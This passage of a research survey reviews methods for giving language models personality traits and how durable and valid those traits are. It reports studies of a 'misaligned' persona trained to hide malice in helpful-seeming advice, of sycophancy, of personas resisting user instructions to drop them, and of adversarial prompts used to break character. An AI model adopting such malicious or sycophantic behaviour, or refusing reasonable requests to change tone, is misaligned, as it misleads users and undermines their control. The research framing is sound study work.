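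*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter test of the parallel. Its researchers predict in advance, from the psychological literature, that high openness and high conscientiousness should help and high neuroticism should hurt. They give the model identical questions with and without the persona and count how often the effect goes in the predicted direction. Applying the same predictions to the average scores of Li and colleagues gives nine checks per model, covering three traits under three methods. The 70B model passes eight and the 8B model passes four, which is about what chance would give for the 8B model.

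The pattern for neuroticism does not hold under any method in the 8B model. With DPO, the highly neurotic version averages 42.4 and the calm one 23.4, and on GSM8K they score 71.9% and 3.0%, nearly the reverse of the 70B results. Other 8B results are too extreme to explain psychologically. The original model solved 60.4% of the problems in one programming test, but after DPO the versions with low conscientiousness, low extraversion or high neuroticism solved none. Introverted people can program, so these versions seem to have failed to produce usable code in the required form.

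Neuron edits give a further reason to doubt that introversion affects a model's reasoning for the same reasons it does in people. The edit for low extraversion was among the most harmful for maths, but the 70B model fine-tuned with SFT or DPO did better with low extraversion than with high. If the reasons were the same as in people, the direction of the effect shouldn't depend on how the trait was induced.

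The resemblance to human psychology therefore probably comes partly from imitation and partly from the choice of model, method and scoring. A large model was trained on a lot of text about careful people who check their work and anxious people who freeze in exams, and it can imitate both. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, reject the parallel on more basic grounds. They compared models' answers on personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers do not fully meet any of them.

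### Setting the strength after training

Fine-tuning on high-extraversion replies produces a very extraverted model, and someone who wants a mildly extraverted one would seem to need new data. *Personality Vector* offers a way round this that needs no further training. Its researchers fine-tuned a separate model on the BIG5-CHAT replies for each end of each trait, and subtracted the original weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the new ones $\theta_p$:

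$$\phi_p=\theta_p-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta'=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\phi_p$$

The difference $\phi_p$ is the personality vector. Unlike a steering vector, it holds one number for each weight in the model. Scaling it by $\alpha$ and adding it to the original weights gives a new set of weights that needs no extra code at run time. If fine-tuning moved a certain weight from 0.300 to 0.312, its entry in the vector is 0.012. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives that weight the value 0.306, setting it to 1 restores the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 1.5 moves the weight beyond its fine-tuned value, to 0.318.

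The researchers tried $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the BFI items as interview questions and had a GPT model rate the answers. Trait scores rose almost in proportion to $\alpha$, with correlations above 0.9, and kept rising when $\alpha$ exceeded 1. Agreeableness could take any value from 1.1 to 4.9. The model's ability to follow instructions stayed about the same.

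When other researchers tested NPTI, agreeableness scores ranged only from 3.0 to 4.2, a gap of 1.2 points, compared with about 3.6 points in Deng and colleagues' own test on LLaMA-3-8B. The models and questions differ, but as with the maths results, NPTI did far worse in other researchers' tests than in its designers'.

These models are also better evidence than Li and colleagues' models that fine-tuning can put a trait into the weights. Each was trained for one end of one trait, so it needs no label to specify which end to express. In one test, the researchers gave each model the prompt "Tell me about yourself in 300 words" and counted words that psychologists associate with the traits.

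Setting all five traits at once is harder. The researchers added five vectors together for each of the 32 combinations of high and low. Instruction following declined once the five values of $\alpha$ summed to more than 2, so they kept each at 0.4 or below. Two vectors may also push the same weight in opposite directions. DaRE reduces these conflicts by setting a random half of the changes to zero and doubling the rest. Merging the vectors with DaRE gave an average correlation of 0.65 between the intended and measured traits, compared with 0.83 for a prompt made of adjectives and 0.43 for NPTI. On word use in the self-descriptions, merging and prompting were about equal, at 0.30 and 0.29. For a full five-trait profile, a prompt is therefore at least as accurate as merging, and it requires no fine-tuning.

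The researchers also report that adding the vectors gives the traits to models that others had fine-tuned from the same Llama base, including one for Korean and one that interprets images. In these mergers they multiplied the personality vector by 1.4 and the changes from the other training by 0.6, which strongly favored the trait.

### Blending checkpoints

A different source of intermediate strengths is the training run itself. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Fusian*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with LoRA on one Myers-Briggs preference at a time and saved the added matrices after every single update. They gave each saved version, or checkpoint, a questionnaire with 50 items per preference pair. A strong answer earns two points for its side, a mild answer earns one and a neutral answer none. The trait percentage is then

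$$P=\frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{left}}+S_{\text{right}}}\times100$$

where $S_{\text{left}}$ and $S_{\text{right}}$ are the points for the two sides. A model with 39 points for extraversion and 11 for introversion is 78% extraverted.

This percentage tends to rise unevenly during training, so a model can be less extraverted after an update than before it, even though every example trained it toward extraversion. Anyone who picks a checkpoint by the amount of training alone may therefore get a weaker trait than they expected. The instability also suggests that small changes in the weights can noticeably shift a questionnaire score, which matters if the trait has to survive further training.

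Chen and Pan discard checkpoints from stretches where the percentage varies too much. From the rest they choose a set spread evenly over the range of percentages. A small network then receives the target percentage and outputs a weight $w_i$ for each chosen checkpoint, with the weights summing to one, and the model runs on the blend

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

An equal blend of a 60% checkpoint and a 90% one won't necessarily produce a 75% model, so the network has to learn by trial and error. After each attempt, the blended model answers the questionnaire, and the network gets a reward that falls quickly as the result moves away from the target, plus a bonus if the result is very close.

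The blended models missed their targets by 6.8 percentage points on average. Using the nearest single checkpoint gave an error of 10.2, and scaling a personality vector gave 11.4. Prompting Qwen3-14B to be, for example, 70% extraverted gave an error of 23.3 or 24.5, depending on the prompt. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that scored 50% every time would have an average error of 25, so the number in those prompts had almost no effect.

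Chen and Pan conclude that prompts can't control a trait precisely, but Cho and Cheong's numerical prompts did much better, apparently because they also explained what the trait involves. The 6.8 is probably too favourable as well, because the same questionnaire supplied both the rewards and the final scores. The network may have learned to produce the target scores on those 50 items rather than to set a strength that would show in conversation. The percentage is also an odd measure of strength, because a model that gives one mildly extraverted answer and 49 neutral ones counts as 100% extraverted.

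### Fine-tuning, examples and steering side by side

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared three methods on two small models, using one family of data. One was to put example replies for all the traits in the prompt and then ask for a particular trait. Another was to fine-tune with LoRA, and the third was to add a steering vector. A classifier measured how much more often the trait appeared than in the unaltered model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU and practical assistant tasks with a benchmark called GAIA. Averaged over the five traits, with changes in accuracy in percentage points, their results are:

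| Model | Method | Trait gain | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Examples in the prompt | +0.69 | −7.0 | +7.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuning | +0.74 | −7.2 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Steering vector | +0.39 | −26.0 | −7.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Examples in the prompt | +0.65 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Fine-tuning | +0.75 | −1.2 | +2.0 |

Fine-tuning produced the strongest traits on average, mainly because of agreeableness. On LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuning raised agreeableness by 0.95, while examples raised it by 0.32. For extraversion, examples did slightly better on both models. No method raised openness by more than 0.24, since both models already sound open.

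Handa and colleagues write that fine-tuning consistently reduces ability more than examples do. Their figures support this only for Gemma on GAIA. On MMLU, the two methods lowered Gemma's score by practically the same amount, and fine-tuning lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score by almost nothing. Li and colleagues' SFT lowered the same LLaMA model's MMLU score from 51.2 to about 41, so the loss seems to depend more on the data and the test set-up than on fine-tuning itself.

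Steering performed worst, but the test conditions were unfavorable to it. Blas and colleagues also found that vectors hardly worked in the smallest Gemma model they tried, and Handa and colleagues report no steering results for LLaMA-3-8B. Steering toward agreeableness lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 45 points. Bhandari and colleagues' vectors never lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score by more than 2.2 points, so the 45-point drop probably occurred because the steering was too strong for a small model.

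The three methods also used slightly different data. The steering vectors used high-trait and low-trait replies, while fine-tuning and the prompts used only high-trait ones. The comparison therefore leaves out the low half of each scale, where neuron edits did the most damage and where Li and colleagues found the only case of training beating a one-sentence prompt on questionnaires. The classifier came from the same earlier project as the training replies, which may have favoured the fine-tuned models.

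Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B for any of the five traits also made it lean more toward stereotypes on BBQ, a test that asks about people from different social groups without giving enough information to answer. The increase ranged from 4.7 points for extraversion to 16.4 for agreeableness.

Handa and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when a stable trait matters more than ability. Their stability score, which measures how evenly a method affects the three benchmarks, is almost the same for fine-tuning (0.0363) and examples (0.0366), and lower for steering (0.0326). They did not test whether a fine-tuned trait lasts through a conversation or withstands an instruction to drop it.

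## Training a character from written principles, and whether it resists instructions to drop it

Anthropic trains the character of its Claude models from a written description. A label in the prompt, such as "openness - high", isn't a reliable way to give a chatbot the same character in every conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company first trained a character from a description, with Claude 3. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, for example that Claude likes to look at things from many perspectives but isn't afraid to disagree with views it thinks are unethical or mistaken. For each trait, Claude wrote messages that a person might send, answered each one several times with the list in view, and ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used these rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies,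 and then used that model to train Claude. People chose the traits and checked their effects, but no human rated the answers.

The list has since become a long prose document called a constitution. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that in late 2025 a researcher got a Claude model to reproduce long passages of it, before Anthropic had announced that it existed. The episode shows how thoroughly training had stored the text, though a model can recite a description without behaving as it describes. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of January 2026, says the company uses the document at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to write training data, such as conversations where the constitution might be relevant.

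Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* favours general values over strict rules, partly because training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, it might also put avoiding blame ahead of users' needs in other situations.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. It states how the finished model should behave, whereas Anthropic's first constitution, from 2022, was a list of principles to use during training. Lambert points out that outsiders can't check whether the companies do what they say. Anthropic's 2024 account contains no measurements, so outsiders had to build their own version to test whether such a character lasts.

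### From a constitution to a trained persona

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, including Lambert, released the first open version of character training, with code, data and models, in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, flourishing, loving and misaligned. The flourishing persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, and the misaligned one hides malice in advice that seems helpful.

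The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. One statement for the humorous persona is that it finds thoughtful ways to bring some levity even to serious topics.

The first stage of training is DPO, with preferred replies from a larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, and rejected replies from the student, the model in training. Both models answer the same messages, which come from a general instruction dataset and from a set written to bring out each statement in the constitution. The teacher's system prompt contains the constitution and instructions to express the traits but never mention them. The teacher reasons before it answers, and the researchers write the opening of that reasoning so that it considers the traits first. The student gets none of these instructions.

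The training data leaves out the constitution and the teacher's reasoning, so the student learns to answer an ordinary message in character, whereas Li and colleagues' models were always given the trait's name. Maiya and colleagues also add a term to the DPO loss that rewards the student for making the preferred reply more likely. Plain DPO can succeed merely by making the rejected reply less likely, and the added term makes this harder.

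The second stage is SFT on 12,000 texts that the student writes after the first stage. For 10,000 of these, the student answers one of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a diary entry about its values or a letter to an earlier version of itself. When asked for an encyclopedia article, the nonchalant Llama claimed that its name stands for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The other 2,000 are ten-turn conversations in which the student plays both sides. The prompt gives it complete freedom in half of these conversations and invites the two copies to reflect on themselves in the other half.

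The model is meant to fill in details of the character that ten statements can't cover. For example, when asked for a haiku, the original Llama writes about snow and moonlight. After the first stage, the humorous version still writes about snowflakes. After the second, it writes "My thoughts are popcorn". This is a single selected example, but it shows the kind of change the researchers wanted.

### Which traits the trained model chooses

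Maiya and colleagues measure the change without a questionnaire. They give a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and tell it to adopt whichever it prefers without revealing its choice. The model then answers a message from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and GLM 4.5 Air judges which of the two traits the answer shows. The researchers call the result a revealed preference.

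They repeat this 25,000 times with random pairs from a list of about 150 traits, so each trait comes up about 330 times. From the choices they compute Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of two traits, the usual formula for the probability that the model chooses A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A trait that is 200 points ahead of another should therefore win about 76% of the time.

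Before training, the three models preferred different traits. Qwen leaned toward methodical and formal, Llama toward colloquial, and Gemma's highest-scoring trait was anxious. The rank correlation between the models' scores averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the loving persona. The scores also spread out, which means the models had become more consistent about which traits they chose and avoided.

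Some of this agreement was to be expected, because all three student models were trained on replies from GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge. They may have converged partly on GLM 4.5 Air's version of a loving assistant. Still, the result shows that the training outweighs much of the difference between the original models.

The measure can also distinguish similar personas. Training for either the flourishing or the loving persona lowered the scores of traits like arrogance, but the flourishing model emphasized ethics more and was less sycophantic, while the loving model was gentler and more contemplative.

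The constitutions describe only desired behaviour, but opposing traits still fell in the Elo scores. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitutions as well as their wording. However, Elo scores are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise. Better support for their view is that arrogance, a natural opposite of the loving persona, was among the traits that fell.

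### Telling the model to drop the persona

A trained persona should remain when a user asks the model to stop acting. To test this, Maiya and colleagues took 500 messages they hadn't used in training and added one of eight instructions to each. In some instructions, they asked the model to be its real self, for example to ignore any notion of role-play or to answer in the way that feels most like itself. In others, they asked for a particular manner, such as a neutral tone or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

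They compared four ways of producing each persona: the full training, the first stage alone, a system prompt containing the constitution, and a steering vector. For each of the three models, they trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas a reply expressed, using replies to the same messages without the added instructions. They measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that are right with the share of each persona's replies it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

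Traits set by system prompts were the least durable, and the models often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering lasted much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The fine-tuned models had the highest average scores, and full training did better than the first stage alone.

This is probably the best evidence so far that training can give a model a persona that withstands an instruction to drop it. The comparison somewhat favors training over prompting, because "Ignore any previous stylistic instructions" tells a prompted model to disregard exactly what gave it the persona. The weak result for steering on Qwen may also be partly due to tuning, since the researchers set the steering strength for each model by hand, at values from 0.7 to 525.

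The average over the eight instructions also combines successes with failures. If a user asks for the model's natural voice and it replies sarcastically, sarcasm has become its default, as intended. But a model that is still sarcastic when asked for a neutral tone has failed to follow a reasonable request. Developers may not want that much resistance. Anthropic, for example, writes that it doesn't want Claude to treat its traits as rules it never deviates from.

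The classifier measures whether the persona is recognisable, not how strong it is. It assigns every reply to one of the 11 personas, with no "none" option, so a mostly neutral reply with one warm phrase might still count as loving.

A prompt for a different character is a harder test than a request for neutrality. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, an undated manuscript, anonymous researchers took the released Qwen models for the loving, sarcastic and misaligned personas and gave each of them each of the three constitutions as a system prompt. The nine combinations answered moral dilemmas, and language models compared the answers by how well they fitted each constitution. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the training and how much from the prompt:

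| Constitution used for scoring | Due to training | Due to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcastic | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misaligned | 42.6% | 57.4% |

The loving model stayed loving under the other prompts, but a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's malice. The researchers suggest that the two differed because Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful and harmless. If so, a persona resists contrary prompts best when it agrees with the model's earlier training, and large differences between the 11 personas are lost in an average. The misaligned model's results are the least certain, because the trained models also served as judges and a misaligned model may judge badly.

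The loving and sarcastic models still withstood contrary prompts much better than Frising and Balcells's steering vector did.

In *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a looser replication, a blogger trained Llama 3.1 8B on five other personas, with the stages in a different order. Training also made the model more resistant to breaking character in this replication. Adversarial prompts succeeded 35% of the time after training, compared with 65% for the original model.

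### When the first reply is out of character

In Maiya and colleagues' other durability test, the fine-tuned model has to continue a conversation from a reply that doesn't fit its persona. The original model answers the user's first message in its usual manner, the user writes "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model responds. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores for this second reply, averaged over the 11 personas.

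| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After the first stage, the models often copied the assistant manner of the earlier reply. The second stage removed most of this effect, and Maiya and colleagues credit the introspective data. But each first-stage example contains one message and one reply, while the second stage includes 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which every turn is in character. The models may have improved mainly because they were trained to keep up a persona over several turns, whatever the conversations were about. The second stage also adds about eight million tokens of training to the first stage's six million. Training on ten-turn conversations about ordinary subjects would help separate these explanations, and the researchers call for experiments that vary the source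 and amount of the data.

The test did not include prompted or steered models, so it doesn't show whether training is better than those methods here. A second reply is also very early in a conversation, so the test shows little about later replies, such as the twentieth.

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a later paper by other researchers, retested the released models, leaving out the misaligned persona. On ordinary chat messages, the classifier scored 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. The paper presents this as a reproduction of the second-reply scores, but its models answered a first message, which is easier because there is no earlier reply to resist. When the same models wrote emails as part of a longer task with software tools, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

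### Coherence and ability

Persona training is of little use if it makes the replies worse. GLM 4.5 Air compared pairs of replies and chose the more coherent one, taking the intended persona into account. Maiya and colleagues kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. These are the percentages of comparisons that the fully trained model won:

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
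|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
| Steering vector | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| First stage only | 77.0 | 75.4 | 87.9 |

The steered replies could be very exaggerated. When asked whether vaccines are just a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced a long string of capitals and hyphenated words, while the trained one made a dry remark about hours of careful fact-checking. Gemma's result against the prompt is close to a tie, given a standard error of 6.2 points. The researchers found that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models when prompted.

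The judge may have favoured the trained models because they had learned from its own replies. This bias is less likely to explain why they did better than models given only the first stage of training, since both had learned from the same replies and the student wrote the data for the second stage.

Maiya and colleagues tested three of the personas on five standard benchmarks to measure ability. The table shows the original models' average scores and the change after training, in percentage points.

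| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −10.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −3.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 | −3.5 |

They conclude that only the misaligned persona noticeably reduces ability, and that this may be by design because its constitution calls for misleading answers. The average scores support this conclusion, but the individual test scores support it less strongly. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell by 6.8 points with the flourishing persona and 7.3 with the loving one, with standard errors of only about 1.2 points. A drop on this test is odd for a persona meant to tell hard truths. A gain of more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, hides the loss in Qwen's average.

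The researchers scored all five tests using the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, so the results, like the MMLU scores of steered models, show little about how the training affects long calculations.

Training a model on one persona can also change how strongly it shows others. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, a Qwen model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the original model on the misaligned constitution, compared with 115 points for the model trained to be misaligned. Prompting Qwen to be sarcastic didn't have this effect, apparently because the judges saw the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance.

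### A trait with a correct answer, in larger models

Maiya and colleagues trained no model above 8 billion parameters and used language models for all the judging. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, two Qwen and two Gemma with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to be cautious with money and other resources. Each choice that tests this trait has a correct answer, so it can be scored without a language model judge. They chose the trait because a risk-averse AI system with bad aims might accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than take the risk of rebelling.

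The constitution specifies how much the model should value an amount of money $x$:

$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$$

A coin flip for \$100 or nothing then has an average value of $-(0.5e^{-1}+0.5)$, or about −0.684. A guaranteed \$38 has the same value, so the model should choose a guaranteed \$40 over the coin flip, but the coin flip over a guaranteed \$37.

The training differs from Maiya and colleagues' method. The student answers open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the same model, reads those answers with the constitution in its prompt. Training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. Because both start as the same model, the student doesn't pick up another model's style along with the trait.

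Both Gemma models nearly matched their prompted teachers on a multiple-choice test of such decisions, while the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. On all four models, statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures for what to do when a decision involves resources. Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made the result worse.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the decisions, for example by hiding them in a larger piece of work, requiring a tool call or replacing the percentages with words such as "likely". The best Qwen students made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on example answers in the original test format. On Gemma, training on example answers did at least as well as training on a written character. The written character had an advantage only on Qwen, which had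 learned it less well than Gemma on the original test, and that advantage was measured using the best of twelve constitutions.

The training also had unintended effects. The largest Gemma model became risk-averse, as intended, but was too cautious on every question designed to check for the right degree of risk aversion. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues didn't test whether the models would resist an instruction to drop the trait, so the only evidence on that comes from the smaller models.

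## Whether trait scores match behaviour

Dhoot and colleagues measured caution by the choices their models made. Most of the other traits described so far were measured by questionnaire scores or a judge's ratings. If such a trait appears only in how a model describes itself, how long it lasts matters little.

In experiments where a prompt tells a large model to be extraverted, the model's questionnaire score predicts fairly well how extraverted its writing sounds. Trait scores are much worse at predicting choices, such as how many risks a model takes in a game.

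### What a questionnaire score can show

When a prompt induces a trait in nearly the same words as the questionnaire that measures it, the model can copy some of its answers from the prompt, as Caron and Srivastava's test suggested. A higher score after such a prompt is therefore weak evidence of a trait. *MindShift* (2025) nevertheless treats such shifts in scores as evidence that a test is valid. It used prompts to bias models toward certain traits, then gave them the MMPI, a clinical personality questionnaire. The scores of large instruction-tuned models moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the models understood the prompts and the items, but a model that understood both would get the same result even if its behaviour outside the questionnaire had not changed.

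Another problem is that some items are about parties and other human activities. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether more suitable items would solve this. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each one 30 times to 25 models. The answers were very consistent and formed five stable traits, including verbosity and guardedness. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' replies on the same traits.

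The self-reports hardly matched these ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, since correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 would still have been possible. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, even though people and LLM judges largely agreed on which models were guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models that could be chance, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote. Questionnaire items about parties therefore explain only part of the mismatch.

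### Rewording and reordering the questions

A score should also stay about the same when the experimenter asks the same thing in another way. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the 300-item IPIP-NEO with three wordings of the instructions, all taken from earlier studies. They also reversed the order of the answer options or the direction of the scale. These are two of ChatGPT's average scores:

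| Answer format | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Extraversion, reversed | Neuroticism, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| A number from 1 to 5 | 2.47 | 2.52 | 3.60 | 3.55 |

ChatGPT looks very extraverted or rather introverted depending on the format. Its neuroticism scores are almost the same as its extraversion scores in nearly every row, which suggests that it mostly favoured a particular answer regardless of the item. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, likewise found that models answer reverse-coded items differently from people. These items state the opposite of a trait, such as "I am introverted" in a test of extraversion.

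Some of the differences may come from the scoring. In the last row, 1 originally meant "agree" and 5 meant "disagree", and Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they converted the numbers. If they didn't, 2.47 on the original scale equals 3.53 on the reversed one, close to the 3.60 they measured, so ChatGPT would have answered consistently in that format.

Changing the order of the questions seems to matter less. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT models gave reliable scores when researchers reordered or translated the questions, and another in which an older OpenAI model answered consistently when questions were rephrased and options reordered. So not every study finds the sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues describe. However, a model can consistently give answers that don't match its behaviour, as happened in Contreras's study.

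### The case for questionnaire scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that the scores are meaningful. They gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 related tests, including measures of aggression and creativity. To imitate a population of test takers, they combined 50 short self-descriptions with different instructions and answer scales, which gave 1,250 sets of answers per model. They presented each item separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

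In large instruction-tuned models, answers to items about the same trait rose and fell together, and the two questionnaires agreed, with an average correlation of 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. The scores also related to the other tests much as they do in people. For example, agreeable profiles scored low on aggression. Models without instruction tuning failed these checks. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.00 in the base version of Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.82 in the chat version. The positive results are more convincing because the method can also give negative ones.

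These checks only compare questionnaires with other questionnaires, so Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media posts. Each of the 2,250 prompts set a trait to one of nine levels with phrases such as "extremely energetic". Separate software then rated the personality in the posts. The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

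The comparison with people favours the models, because the same prompt specified the trait for both the questionnaire and the posts. The prompt's nine trait levels also covered extremes that few people reach, which tends to raise a correlation. Gupta and colleagues also object to the simulated population, which they compare to one person taking the test many times in different roles. But a chatbot's behaviour is mostly writing, so if a model prompted to be anxious scores high on anxiety and also writes anxiously, its score predicts an important part of its behaviour, at least while the prompt is present.

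### Choices in games and dilemmas

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested models' choices instead of their writing style. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a self-control questionnaire, then tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some bring rewards and others penalties. In another, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and counts as sycophantic if it changes its answer to agree with the user. The remaining tasks measured social bias and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

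Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, which is about what chance would give. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links went in the human direction.

This part of the study is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it seems. Each model's scores varied only because of random sampling, temperature settings and three ordinary system prompts. No model was given a different personality, so there was little personality change for its behaviour to reflect.

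The team's experiment with persona prompts avoids this problem. They told the models to be agreeable, then tested how well a score revealed whether the persona was present. If $p$ is the probability that it was and $z$ is the score in standard deviations, the model they fitted has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta z+\ldots$$

where the dots stand for a constant and other variables, such as which model answered. In one result, $\beta$ was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. Raising the agreeableness score by one standard deviation therefore multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Across three styles of prompt, $\beta$ for sycophancy never exceeded about 0.32. A prompt for self-control also raised self-reported self-control without reliably changing the number of cards the models turned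 over.

An agreeable persona prompt changes what a model reports about itself far more than whether it gives in to a user. Giving in may not be the right test of agreeableness, though, since a kind person can still hold firm on a moral question. In people, too, broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behaviour more closely. They rewrote questionnaire items as statements about the advice a model gives, then turned each statement into scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. Grok 4 recommended booking it, while a group of ten people all preferred to wait.

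The comparison between advice and self-reports used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so that no answer was obviously right. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the middle of the scale may not correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half the scenarios. A more serious problem is that the models that rated themselves as more impulsive often didn't give more impulsive advice.

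### Asking about the exact behaviour

Several of the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion* went on to test whether more specific questions would work better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about the behaviour itself, for example how carefully they intended to turn over cards in the game. They ran each task either in the same conversation as the questions or in a separate one. The table shows the correlations between self-report and behaviour:

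| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Specific questions clearly matched behaviour better than Big Five traits did. On the first three tasks, the best Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07 with behaviour in the same conversation. But for sycophancy, the link between the specific answers and behaviour disappeared once the model could no longer read those answers, so they had probably influenced the behaviour. When the researchers combined the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a positive correlation across separate conversations.

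Models made more stereotyped associations when they reported a stronger intention to avoid social bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as expected, since people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern, but anyone who took the self-reports at face value would still wrongly expect less bias.

They also gave the models 30 different character descriptions. These usually made self-reports more stable between conversations, but they did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. A persona can therefore look durable on repeated questionnaires even when its scores do not match the model's behaviour.

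### What LLM judges add

Using an LLM judge avoids relying on the model's ratings of itself, but many of the replies that judges score are still self-descriptions. For example, when asked in PersonalityBench whether it would approach an influential stranger, the model only describes what it would do.

Judges also weigh features of a text differently from people. In Contreras's study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 and with people's at 0.18. Differences in length and formatting did not explain this gap, which is only just statistically significant. Still, a researcher relying on judges alone would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

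Trait scores are also likely to miss exaggeration, because rating how strongly a trait shows gives no basis for lowering the score when a reply overdoes it. Maiya and colleagues steered a Llama model to be sarcastic, and it answered in strings of capitals, which could still score highly for sarcasm. A separate fluency score can catch text that breaks down, but a fluent caricature would score well on both the trait and fluency.

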